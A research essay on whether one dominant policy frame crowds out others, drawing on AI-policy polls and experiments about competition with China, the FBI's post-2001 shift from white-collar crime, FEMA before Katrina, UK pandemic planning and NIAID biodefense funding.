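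That drop deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, but the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small fall is still possible, but one of 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the second study's participants were British, and the third study recruited nobody in Britain.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim is untrue. Hoes and Gilardi wrote more cautiously in their results that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas a dominant frame can fill the news for years. Participants could also give every danger a high score, because the ratings did not require them to choose among dangers.

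### Arms-race messages

The dominant frame in Washington is the contest with China rather than extinction, and an older experiment comes closer to testing that frame. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included it in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, published the results in 2019 in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

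The researchers told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short articles. The first quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

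Everyone then responded to two statements. One called for more investment in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other called for cooperation with China, possibly including common safety standards, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people's views on military investment barely predicted whether they favored cooperation.

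Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to the report, and its readers were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The article about staying ahead neither raised support for military spending nor lowered support for cooperation. This is only limited evidence against crowding out, because the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a nationalist argument to the competition frame, not the effect of the frame itself. The evidence that the war warning in the Musk article changed readers' views is also limited, because the article quoting Hawking contained the same warning and changed little.

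Some evidence suggests that the China argument can change people's answers. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling effort, asked people about the pace of AI development, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent. However, the poll was not randomized, and some people may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollsters were looking for when the same question came up again after a warning.

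A good modern test would show the China argument to a random half of respondents and then ask everyone about the same AI rules. The closest recent experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to judge packages of rules. The packages varied at random in features such as whether they put safety or innovation first and whether they were national or international. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while political ideology made no difference. But no version included a warning that a rival would get ahead, so the experiment did not test the state-competition frame.

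Legislators' offices might respond to frames differently from the public. In a field experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails emphasized competition and others ethics, and the two drew similar engagement. Offices therefore did not need a competition frame to take an interest in AI. But engaging with an email takes little effort, and the experiment did not require anyone to choose which bill to work on during a session.

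### Polls on AI safety and leading China

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the measured share depends on the scale used. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated US leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a must-win contest. RAND funded the survey from its operating income and philanthropic gifts. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported that 43 percent of 3,488 adults considered it "extremely or very important" for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, and another 34 percent considered it somewhat important. Together, these groups make up 77 percent, close to RAND's figure.

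Neither survey asked what people would give up for American leadership in AI. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. It inferred that this worry reflects broader attitudes toward China rather than fears about AI.

Other polls have asked people to choose between safety and speed or leadership. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a 2025 poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership. Quinnipiac University Poll asked a similar question in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Balara (2025) described a Fox News poll in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, and Goddard (2026) summarized a Politico poll in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

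The polling firm Change Research published its own results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). RMG Research polled voters for Napolitan News Service (2026). The last poll, *AI Toplines* (2026), comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favors stricter rules.

| Poll | Sample | What the question set against safety or regulation | Safety or regulation | Other side |
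|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 voters | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
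| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 voters | Possibly giving up the lead to China | majority | not stated |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 1,000 voters | Rules that might let countries like China lead | 43% | 33% |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Americans | Potentially falling behind | split | split |

Respondents favor safety by the widest margin when its only stated drawback is slower development. The margin is smaller in the Napolitan poll, which asked whether limited or strict regulation was the "bigger risk" and attached the warning about China to strict regulation. It disappears in the Politico poll, even though 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The Fox News poll mentioned China and still found a large majority for caution, but it didn't say that a "careful approach" might make America lose its lead in AI.

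This pattern suggests that the China argument reduces support for AI rules when pollsters spell out the rules' downside. But the polls also differ in sample, date and the kind of rule they describe, which could also explain the pattern. Change Research found a majority for stricter rules even when the US lead was at stake. It had found a similar majority in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would be less competitive globally.

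Sponsors' interests can affect which questions pollsters ask. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers whose livelihoods AI threatens, commissioned the poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor. AIPI's question about speed and review described the reasons for review at greater length than the reasons for speed. It also listed cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, and threats to critical infrastructure as the dangers a review would look for. Those are mainly security dangers, so respondents were largely choosing between two ideas of national security. Their answers provide little evidence about whether the China frame crowds out concern for biased loan decisions or lost jobs.

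Many people hold both concerns. In the Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development, and 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The two figures add up to 159, so at least 59 percent must have held both views.

Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI, but they are almost as likely to worry about losing control of it. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important, a gap of 20 points. The gap was only 5 points when 82 percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats told AIPI that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. If concern about China reduced concern about other AI risks, Republicans should worry much less than Democrats about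 losing control.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults, also found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults rated this extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. However, 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Republicans seem to share most of the worry about losing control but seem less inclined to think AI should slow down.

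The China argument may be more effective against international agreements than against domestic rules. In AIPI's poll, 65 percent supported a formal safety review for advanced models and 19 percent opposed it, after reading that opponents feared red tape and slower innovation. For shared safety standards with other countries, 55 percent were in favor and 26 percent were opposed, after reading the counterargument that adversaries like China would keep developing AI without restrictions. The proposals differ, so China may not account for the whole gap. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently, 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence.

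### From public worry to agency budgets

Public worry could still affect budgets indirectly. *Credible Threat* reports that people who saw a greater threat from COVID-19 or from climate change were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce that threat, after adjusting for politics and demographics. If a dominant frame doesn't reduce worry about other risks, much of the public support for spending on them probably remains too.

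But legislators and officials decide what to fund, and they face limits that survey respondents do not. A respondent can rate ten dangers at 9 out of 10, while an agency with 40 inspectors has to choose where to send each one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

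In 2026 Donald Trump canceled an executive order on testing powerful AI models hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later he issued a weaker order, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts. It set up voluntary government testing 30 days before a model's release, instead of the 90 days in the earlier version. In AIPI's June poll, 65 percent of likely voters wanted the government to make such testing mandatory.

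## Staff moved to a new priority: the FBI, FEMA and British pandemic planning

People can worry about several dangers at once, but an hour that an investigator spends on one case can't be spent on another. After September 11, 2001, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) moved many of its agents to counterterrorism, which lets researchers see what happened to the work those agents left. GAO's *FBI Transformation* (2004) recounts that the FBI's director announced ten priorities in June 2002, with counterterrorism first and white-collar crime (fraud and other nonviolent crimes committed for money) seventh. Because a terrorist attack prompted the new ranking, rather than a change in fraud, the emergency is less likely here than in most cases to have changed the neglected work too.

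The FBI moved far more agents away from ordinary crime than its official staffing plan suggests. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), the FBI formally took 1,143 field positions away from ordinary crime between fiscal years 2000 and 2004, but the number of agents actually working on it fell by 2,190, from 6,664 to 4,474. Headquarters had told field offices to leave no terrorism matter unaddressed, so they borrowed agents from other squads. White-collar crime lost about 500 agents, although the plan cut only 118 positions.

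### Comparing field offices

Trung Nguyen, an accounting researcher, studied the effects by comparing FBI field offices that shifted a lot of their investigative focus from white-collar crime to counterterrorism with offices that shifted less (*The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement*, 2021). The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed, which cancels out permanent differences between offices and trends that affect them all equally.

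According to the inspector general's audit, the FBI referred 103 bank fraud cases to federal prosecutors in the New Orleans area and 104 in the New York City area in 2000. By 2004, the number of agents working on financial crime had fallen from 28 to 20 in New Orleans and risen from 120 to 125 in New York. Referrals fell by 79 in New Orleans and by 4 in New York. If referrals would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both offices, the larger staffing shift in New Orleans caused the 75-case difference. But with only two offices, anything else that happened in Louisiana could explain that difference, so researchers want to compare many offices.

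The auditors visited seven, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published these changes between 2000 and 2004:

| Field office | Agents on financial crime | New financial crime cases | Bank fraud referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −50% | −66% | −85% |
| New Orleans | −29% | −52% | −77% |
| Los Angeles | −21% | −24% | −40% |
| Chicago | −17% | −55% | −69% |
| Miami | −10% | −49% | −63% |
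| San Francisco | −10% | −37% | −41% |
| New York City | +4% | −24% | −4% |

The two offices that lost the largest shares of their agents also had the steepest falls in bank fraud referrals, though one of them, Phoenix, had only 13 referrals to begin with. The pattern was weaker among the other offices. Los Angeles, for example, lost a larger share of its agents than Chicago, but its referrals held up better.

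Nguyen found that white-collar referrals fell significantly more at the offices that had shifted more. Wire fraud, illegal insider trading and fraud within financial institutions also increased more in the areas those offices covered. The rise in fraud is the more important finding for crowding out because it means that the public was worse off. The FBI's drop in referrals alone might matter little if the dropped cases were minor or if other agencies took them.

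An interview in GAO's audit suggests how fewer agents could lead to more fraud. A US attorney said the FBI had raised the minimum loss for opening a white-collar investigation, and that criminals seemed to know this and were passing counterfeit checks for amounts just below the new minimum.

### Testing Nguyen's assumptions

Comparing offices cannot by itself show that losing agents reduced fraud cases, because an office might have given up fraud agents when it had little fraud to investigate. Nguyen therefore used differences in the Muslim population around the country. *The effectiveness of white-collar crime enforcement* (Nguyen, 2018), the Stanford dissertation behind the article, described these differences as a measure of how strongly the shock hit each area. This assumes that the FBI expected to do more counterterrorism work where more Muslims lived, and that this expectation was unrelated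 to local fraud. The measure reflects where the FBI looked for terrorists, whether or not there were any.

The measure isolates the effect of the FBI's shift only if fraud followed the same trend in areas with large and small Muslim populations before 2001 and would have continued to do so without the shift. That is uncertain because many American Muslims live in big metropolitan areas, where banks and brokerages are also concentrated. The stock market slump, the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 and the mortgage boom could all have changed fraud more in those areas than elsewhere. A supervisor at the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) also told GAO that local police had moved officers to counterterrorism, and that this hurt the DEA's drug work more than the FBI's shift did. If police moved more officers in areas where more Muslims lived, Nguyen's method would attribute some of the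 effect on fraud to the FBI when the police had caused it. That effect would still be crowding out, but by more than one agency.

Fraud is also hard to measure. Prosecutions are not a useful measure here because they fall when investigators leave. Bank records avoid that problem, but they depend on how carefully banks report, and Congress tightened banks' reporting duties after the attacks. Better reporting would bias the comparison only if it improved more in the areas with larger staff shifts. Wire fraud also crosses state lines, so the victims may live far from the office that stopped investigating.

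Nguyen asked in the dissertation whether the shift led to weaker enforcement, but asks more cautiously in the published article whether it "is associated with" weaker enforcement. The study is still the best causal evidence covered here of crowding out in a government agency. Three kinds of financial crime moved in the predicted direction, and a rival explanation would have to account for all three as well as the fall in referrals. The method cannot give a national total because it cancels out any effect that all offices shared.

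### Why GAO could not reach a conclusion

GAO had examined the same shift in 2004. It compared the number of cases that federal investigators referred to prosecutors in fiscal year 2001, which ended just after the attacks, with the number in 2003, and called the data inconclusive.

| Type of crime | FBI referrals | Referrals by other federal agencies | All referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar | −23% | +15% | −6% |
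| Drugs | −39% | +4% | −2% |
| Violent | −10% | +49% | +29% |

The FBI referred 1,610 fewer white-collar cases, and other agencies referred 875 more, making up just over half of the loss. The DEA, the federal agency dedicated to drugs, had more than twice as many agents working on drug cases as the FBI did, and it was hiring. The growth in violent crime referrals came mostly from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms and coincided with a national campaign against gangs, so not all of it was a response to the FBI's withdrawal.

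GAO and Nguyen can both be right because they asked different questions. GAO asked whether the whole federal effort had shrunk, while Nguyen asked whether the FBI's own effort had shrunk more in some places and whether crime had then risen there. GAO's national totals could not separate the effect of the shift from other changes between 2001 and 2003. GAO also looked too early to see the full effect. One prosecutor told GAO that his office was still receiving cases that investigators had begun long before the attacks. GAO warned that it could not judge the quality of the cases or say which ones the FBI would have pursued with more agents.

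Despite these warnings, Government Executive reported in the headline of *GAO* (2004), a news story about the audit, that the FBI's new focus was "not harming traditional work". GAO had not found that; it had only failed to detect an effect in two years of mixed data.

The inspector general's audit a year later broke white-collar crime down by type. FBI referrals for financial crime fell from 6,794 in 2000 to 4,193 in 2004. For bank fraud, the FBI made 1,700 fewer referrals and all federal agencies together made 1,701 fewer, so other agencies did not make up the difference. For health care fraud, the health department's inspector general offset a third of the FBI's reduction. The FBI cut back most sharply on small cases. It reduced the number of agents working on bank frauds of under $100,000 from 111 to 20, but only from 287 to 243 on larger ones.

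By contrast, the FBI raised the number of agents working on corporate fraud from 159 to 258 after the energy company Enron collapsed in a huge accounting scandal and the bureau made such fraud its top financial priority. This second shock protected corporate fraud investigations from the shift to terrorism, while frauds that made no headlines lost staff.

The auditors surveyed state and local agencies, and 61 percent reported that the FBI's shift had no effect on their white-collar investigations, while 11 percent said it had helped and 9 percent said it had hurt. Only about a third of the agencies contacted replied. Many local departments had never handled complicated fraud, so they had little to lose when the FBI stopped helping. In interviews, some local officials said their departments lacked the money and expertise to take over bank fraud cases and that many of these crimes went uninvestigated.

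### The longer decline

The most dramatic figures come from a *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* analysis of more than 250,000 cases, described in AviationPros' *FBI's Focus on Fighting Terrorism* (2007), a reprinted Associated Press story. The FBI sent prosecutors 3,500 white-collar cases in 2005, compared with more than 10,000 in 2000. But the story describes the 2000 figure as cases "assigned to agents", and it is far above the official counts of referrals. GAO counted 6,941 white-collar referrals by the FBI in fiscal year 2001. If the newspaper and GAO defined white-collar crime in the same way, the drop from GAO's figure to 3,500 would be about half, not two-thirds.

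The newspaper also estimated about 2,000 more white-collar criminals would have been in prison if the FBI had kept investigating financial crime at its earlier rate. That estimate assumes nothing else would have reduced the rate. A White House budget office spokesman rejected the criticism and said the administration had balanced the FBI's security and criminal work.

White-collar prosecutions kept falling long after the emergency. TRAC's *Slump in FBI White Collar Crime Prosecutions* (2013), from a research center at Syracuse University that obtains government records, estimated that prosecutions recommended by the FBI had fallen 45 percent in ten years. A shortage of agents cannot explain the fall, because their number rose from 11,097 in 2001 to 13,812 in 2012. TRAC's *White-Collar Crime Prosecutions for 2021 Continue Long Term Decline* put that year's prosecutions, across all agencies,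 at about half their level 20 years earlier. A decline that long probably has causes beyond the 2001 shift, though the priorities set then could have become permanent.

Budget decisions helped keep the priorities in place. According to the Center for Public Integrity, FBI director Robert Mueller sought more money for criminal investigators, but the White House budget office turned him down. By 2008 the bureau was pursuing more mortgage fraud cases, but the 2009 budget still favored counterterrorism. Congress had asked for a report on how the FBI divided its workforce, but the report it received contained almost no specifics.

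Something similar may be happening now with immigration. *Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) reports that investigations of tax schemes dropped 63 percent in 2025, and fines for money laundering violations fell 54 percent, as Donald Trump moved federal agents from financial crime to immigration. In May 2025, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that some FBI agents had been told to give white-collar cases lower priority for at least the rest of the year. This episode is a less clear test of crowding out than the one after 2001, because an administration can also want less white-collar enforcement for its own sake.

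### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

Fraud happens every day, so researchers can count cases before and after a staff move. There is no similar record for disaster planning, because a poor plan may do no visible harm until a disaster comes. The evidence on FEMA therefore comes from what investigators reconstructed after Hurricane Katrina.

FEMA was an independent agency until March 2003, when it became part of the Department of Homeland Security. GAO and the House investigators documented that by 2005, terrorism dominated the department's planning scenarios, its grants to first responders and Alabama's training exercises. A terrorism exercise can help officials prepare for a flood, since they practice working together and treating casualties. But it is less likely to cover evacuating a city or sheltering hundreds of thousands of people for weeks.

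The department still included a major hurricane among its planning scenarios. In July 2004 FEMA also brought officials together in Louisiana for "Hurricane Pam", an exercise in which an imaginary storm flooded New Orleans and forced more than a million people to leave. The House investigators concluded that officials had not fully put the exercise's lessons into practice when Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months later. The failure was in the follow-up, which needed money, staff and senior officials' time.

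It is uncertain how much of that failure the priority on terrorism caused. FEMA had also responded slowly to Hurricane Andrew in Florida in 1992, nine years before the attacks. Engineering failures in the New Orleans levees, which were not FEMA's responsibility, caused much of the flooding. State and city officials also made serious mistakes. And we can't observe how an independent FEMA would have responded to the same storm in New Orleans.

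The FBI reassigned its own agents, while Homeland Security used grant conditions to bring a federal priority into the work of people it did not employ, such as emergency planners in Alabama and New Orleans. The FBI also had partners that could take over some of its cases, but no other agency was ready to take over FEMA's job of coordinating the federal response.

### Britain's planning for the wrong pandemic

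In *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), its first report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. It focused on coping with widespread illness and death and gave too little attention to stopping a virus from spreading, so Britain had no system ready for large-scale testing and contact tracing. The national risk register rated new infections other than influenza as a much smaller danger. When Covid-19 arrived, the government all but abandoned the strategy.

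Influenza had crowded out other diseases within pandemic planning, a field that was high on the government's list of risks. A study that counted all pandemic work as one category would have missed this, just as the gap in bank fraud did not show in GAO's total for white-collar crime. The focus on influenza was partly justified, because influenza had caused the worst pandemic of the previous century and another in 2009, but the government was wrong to plan for so little else.

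The Inquiry also examined the diversion of staff from pandemic planning to Brexit work. From 2018 the government prepared for Britain leaving the European Union without a deal, which could have disrupted ports and supplies of food and medicine. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in 2021 that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 full-time equivalent staff to this work. Officials paused some preparation for pandemic influenza to free staff for it. Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 simulation of a severe influenza outbreak, had produced 22 recommendations. The government had completed only eight of them by June 2020, when the pandemic's first wave was receding.

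In this case, there is direct evidence that one priority took staff from another, because officials gave that as their reason for pausing the work. The evidence that the pause led to deaths is much weaker. Much of the paused work concerned influenza, and finishing it might not have helped much if the influenza plan was the wrong one. But some of the paused work, such as preparing care homes for a surge in demand, would have been useful in any pandemic.

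Preparing for a no-deal exit also brought benefits. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that this work on medicine supplies had kept hospitals from running out of drugs at the pandemic's peak. He had an interest in defending the government's preparations, but the claim is plausible, since a list of suppliers and a stock of medicines are useful whatever interrupts deliveries. On balance, the preparations could have helped drug supplies while harming care homes.

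Hindsight affects both of the cases that rely on public inquiries. Governments hold these inquiries after disasters, but not after years in which officials paused a plan and nothing went wrong. A fair estimate of the harm from moving staff would have to include those years.

The British case also shows how a deadline can decide which risk gets the staff. Ministers knew the date on which Britain might leave without a deal, and they knew that voters would blame them if lorries stopped at Dover that morning. Each month's delay in pandemic planning seemed to do little harm, because nobody knew when a pandemic would come. Britain eventually left with a deal on January 31, 2020, the day officials announced the country's first two cases of Covid-19.

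## Grant records: biodefense research after 2001

A few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a ten-year review from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Ari Schuler, an analyst at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity, estimated that federal spending on civilian biodefense, the protection of the public against biological attack, rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Part of this 18-fold increase went to health departments and a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines, and much of the rest paid for research.

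A large share of the research money went to NIAID, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. In *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (2002), NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, described a proposed increase of $1.5 billion for 2003, the largest for any institute in NIH's history. NIAID also funds research on ordinary infections and keeps records of its grants, so crowding out should be easier to measure there than in disaster planning. Yet in 2005 a group of microbiologists and NIAID drew opposite conclusions from those grants.

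### The microbiologists' count

More than 750 microbiologists signed *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005), a protest that *Science* published on March 4, 2005. They told Zerhouni, the NIH director, that biodefense was drawing money, institutions and scientists away from other research on microbes. The letter compared the grants awarded in fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005.

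| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microorganisms outside biodefense | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microorganisms | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

Model microorganisms are well-studied species, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*, that scientists use to learn how cells work in general. The letter's signers also wrote that tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia were more important subjects that were losing money to research on bioweapons agents, according to a University of California, San Francisco news story about signers there (UCSF, 2005). Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 scientists on NIH's own staff then joined the criticism.

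NIAID replied two weeks later in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). One of its objections was that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, which would lower the number of grants counted in it. The last column of the table adjusts for this by comparing awards per year, and both declines remain, though they are smaller.

A more serious objection concerned which grants the microbiologists had counted. Before NIH funds a project, a panel of scientists called a study section scores the application. The letter counted grants from four study sections. According to NIAID, 21 study sections reviewed its applications on bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 did by 2004. If applications moved from the letter's four study sections to others, its count would fall even if scientists won as many grants as before.

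NIAID responded with its own count of grants from all the panels. The total rose sharply when the biodefense money arrived in 2003, but NIAID did not separate biodefense grants from the others. A surge in grants on anthrax and plague could have raised the total while other research on bacteria shrank, as the letter alleged.

The letter's count of bioweapons grants also came from searching project summaries in a public database. NIAID pointed out that the word "plague" appears in more summaries than there are grants to study the plague bacterium. After 2001, scientists also had a new reason to mention such agents, because it might help them get funded. The 15-fold increase may therefore be inaccurate, though NIAID's own records clearly show that biodefense grants multiplied.

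### NIAID's budget and grants

NIAID mainly argued that biodefense money was added to its other funds and did not reduce them. The shares below are calculated from the annual figures it published for both.

| Fiscal year | Non-biodefense budget, $ million | Biodefense budget, $ million | Biodefense share | Non-biodefense grants | Biodefense grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,744 | 33 | 2% | 3,168 | 82 |
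| 2001 | 1,999 | 42 | 2% | 3,242 | 95 |
| 2002 | 2,153 | 187 | 8% | 3,398 | 190 |
| 2003 | 2,445 | 1,162 | 32% | 3,478 | 491 |
| 2004 | 2,542 | 1,600 | 39% | 3,376 | 741 |
| 2005 | 2,646 | 1,658 | 39% | 3,280 | 887 |

Non-biodefense research fell from 98 percent of NIAID's budget to 61 percent in four years, but its funding grew every year and was 52 percent higher in 2005 than in 2000. The budget figures therefore show no displacement of non-biodefense research as a whole.

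The grant records do not show what would have happened without the anthrax letters, since Congress was already doubling NIH's budget when the letters arrived. NIH's other institutes offer a rough comparison, because they shared in that doubling but received little of the biodefense money. Between 2001 and 2005, their non-biodefense funds grew by 30 percent, while NIAID's grew by 32 percent. If NIAID's had grown by only 30 percent, the institute would have had about $38 million less for non-biodefense research in 2005. By this comparison, biodefense did not slow the growth of NIAID's other funding.

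The comparison would miss any harm that biodefense did to all the institutes equally, for example by making Congress less willing to raise NIH's budget again. NIAID argued that this had not happened, because the administration had already decided to give the new money to NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. If so, the money was never available for tuberculosis or basic research on bacteria. NIAID was in a good position to know, but it also had an interest in protecting its budget. The signers of the letter had an interest too, since many depended on NIH grants.

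The grant counts support the microbiologists better. Non-biodefense grants peaked at 3,478 in 2003 and fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, a drop of 198, or 6 percent. Over the same two years, the number of biodefense grants rose by 396. NIAID blamed rising costs and a flattening budget, and denied that it had cut spending. Its figures confirm that spending on non-biodefense grants rose by 9 percent. But the average grant grew by 16 percent, from about $426,000 to $495,000 a year, which is more than ordinary inflation can explain. Either NIAID was also funding larger grants, or it had held down payments in 2003.

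This fall is a small displacement in the number of projects, and the 2005 figure was still slightly above the 3,242 grants of 2001. New awards could have fallen more sharply than the total. Most grants run for several years, so a sharp fall in new awards would take years to show fully in the total. In 2004, NIAID made 845 new non-biodefense awards, about a quarter of the non-biodefense grants it was supporting that year.

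NIAID's totals also combine research on bacteria with research on HIV, allergies and the immune system, so they could hide a decline in one field. NIAID listed funding increases between 2000 and 2004 for 15 groups of diseases and microbes, including 105 percent for tuberculosis and 63 percent for staphylococci and enterococci, which cause many hospital infections. These figures undercut the letter's claim about tuberculosis. But none of the 15 groups consisted of model microorganisms, for which the letter had reported the steepest decline. It remains plausible that biodefense displaced research on those organisms, though a count from four panels cannot prove it.

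Much of the new money also went to things other than the grants university scientists depend on, so those grants could still be hard to get even though NIAID's budget had soared. Spending on research project grants rose by about $250 million from 2002 to 2003, but their share of the budget fell from 64.5 percent to 47.4 percent. Contracts more than doubled, to $784 million, and construction received another $373 million.

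In 2004, applications to NIAID succeeded nearly as often outside biodefense (23.5 percent) as within it (25.9 percent). But one would also expect similar rates if scientists had moved into biodefense until it became about as competitive as other fields. The letter included a complaint about just such a move. NIAID replied that scientists who changed fields still added to knowledge of infectious disease, but it did not say how many had moved.

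### Who paid for the anthrax vaccine

One transfer is much harder to dispute. In 2003 the White House budget office told NIAID to pay for a new anthrax vaccine. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham 2003) describes how researchers ended up paying for it. The budget office had agreed with Fauci to add $250 million to NIAID's budget for 25 million doses. Congress objected to NIH buying medicines and removed the money, but the administration still expected NIAID to obtain the vaccine. Fauci called this an "unfunded mandate". NIAID had to find the revised cost of $233 million over two years.

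NIAID raised part of the money for the anthrax program by shortening grants by six months, so a five-year award lasted four and a half years. The Advocate's *White House to shift AIDS research funds to anthrax program* (2003), citing *Newsday*, reported that more than 500 researchers were affected, including scientists working on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Members of Congress Henry Waxman and Jeff Bingaman tried to reverse the decision, arguing that the country should not take money from work on existing diseases to prepare for a possible anthrax attack.

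Most of the $233 million nevertheless came from biodefense itself. Infection Control Today reported that the budget office planned to take $145 million from 2003, half of it from biodefense, a quarter from AIDS research and a quarter from other research. According to Fauci, biodefense would cover the whole cost in 2004. Research outside biodefense, including AIDS research, therefore lost about $73 million, or 3 percent of NIAID's non-biodefense budget for 2003. Some anthrax researchers also had their grants shortened. Alex Strongin's team, which was looking for drugs to block an anthrax toxin, asked for five years of funding, was approved for four and received three and a half.

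The sum was modest, but this episode is the best evidence of displacement in the dispute. Officials named the programs that would lose money and what the money would be used for, so there is no need to infer the cause from a trend. The episode also weakens NIAID's later assurance that biodefense funds did not compete with other research. NIAID had set aside money for biodefense, but nothing stopped the White House from taking money from other programs when biodefense costs exceeded those funds.

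In 2004, Congress created Project BioShield, a separate program that provided $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons. The government could then pay for the next vaccine without shortening NIH grants.

### Security rules and the cost of research

In response to the letters, Congress also passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that restricted who could work with dangerous microbes and added many procedures for laboratories that kept them. *Pathogen Security* cites a warning from the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that such rules could hinder the search for vaccines and drugs, leaving society more vulnerable to the diseases the rules were meant to guard against.

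Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this by comparing publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. According to CMU Portugal's summary, *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), the US grant money spent per paper rose two- to fivefold. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports the underlying figures, a fall from 17 papers per million dollars to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola.

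The laws may not have caused all of this decline. Funding rose quickly at the same time, and a new laboratory has to buy equipment and train people before it can publish much. Some of the money also went toward developing vaccines and drugs, which can be valuable without producing many papers. To isolate the effect of the laws, researchers would need a similar field that received a comparable surge of money without such laws.

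Several harms that critics had predicted did not appear. Dias and colleagues found no mass departure of American scientists and no sign that a few institutions had come to control the field. More people published on these microbes after 2002 than before, and the US Army collaborated more widely. However, scientists entered and left the field more often than in the comparison field, research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections. Americans also published with foreign colleagues less often in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, but more often in Ebola research.

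### More laboratories and the risk from insiders

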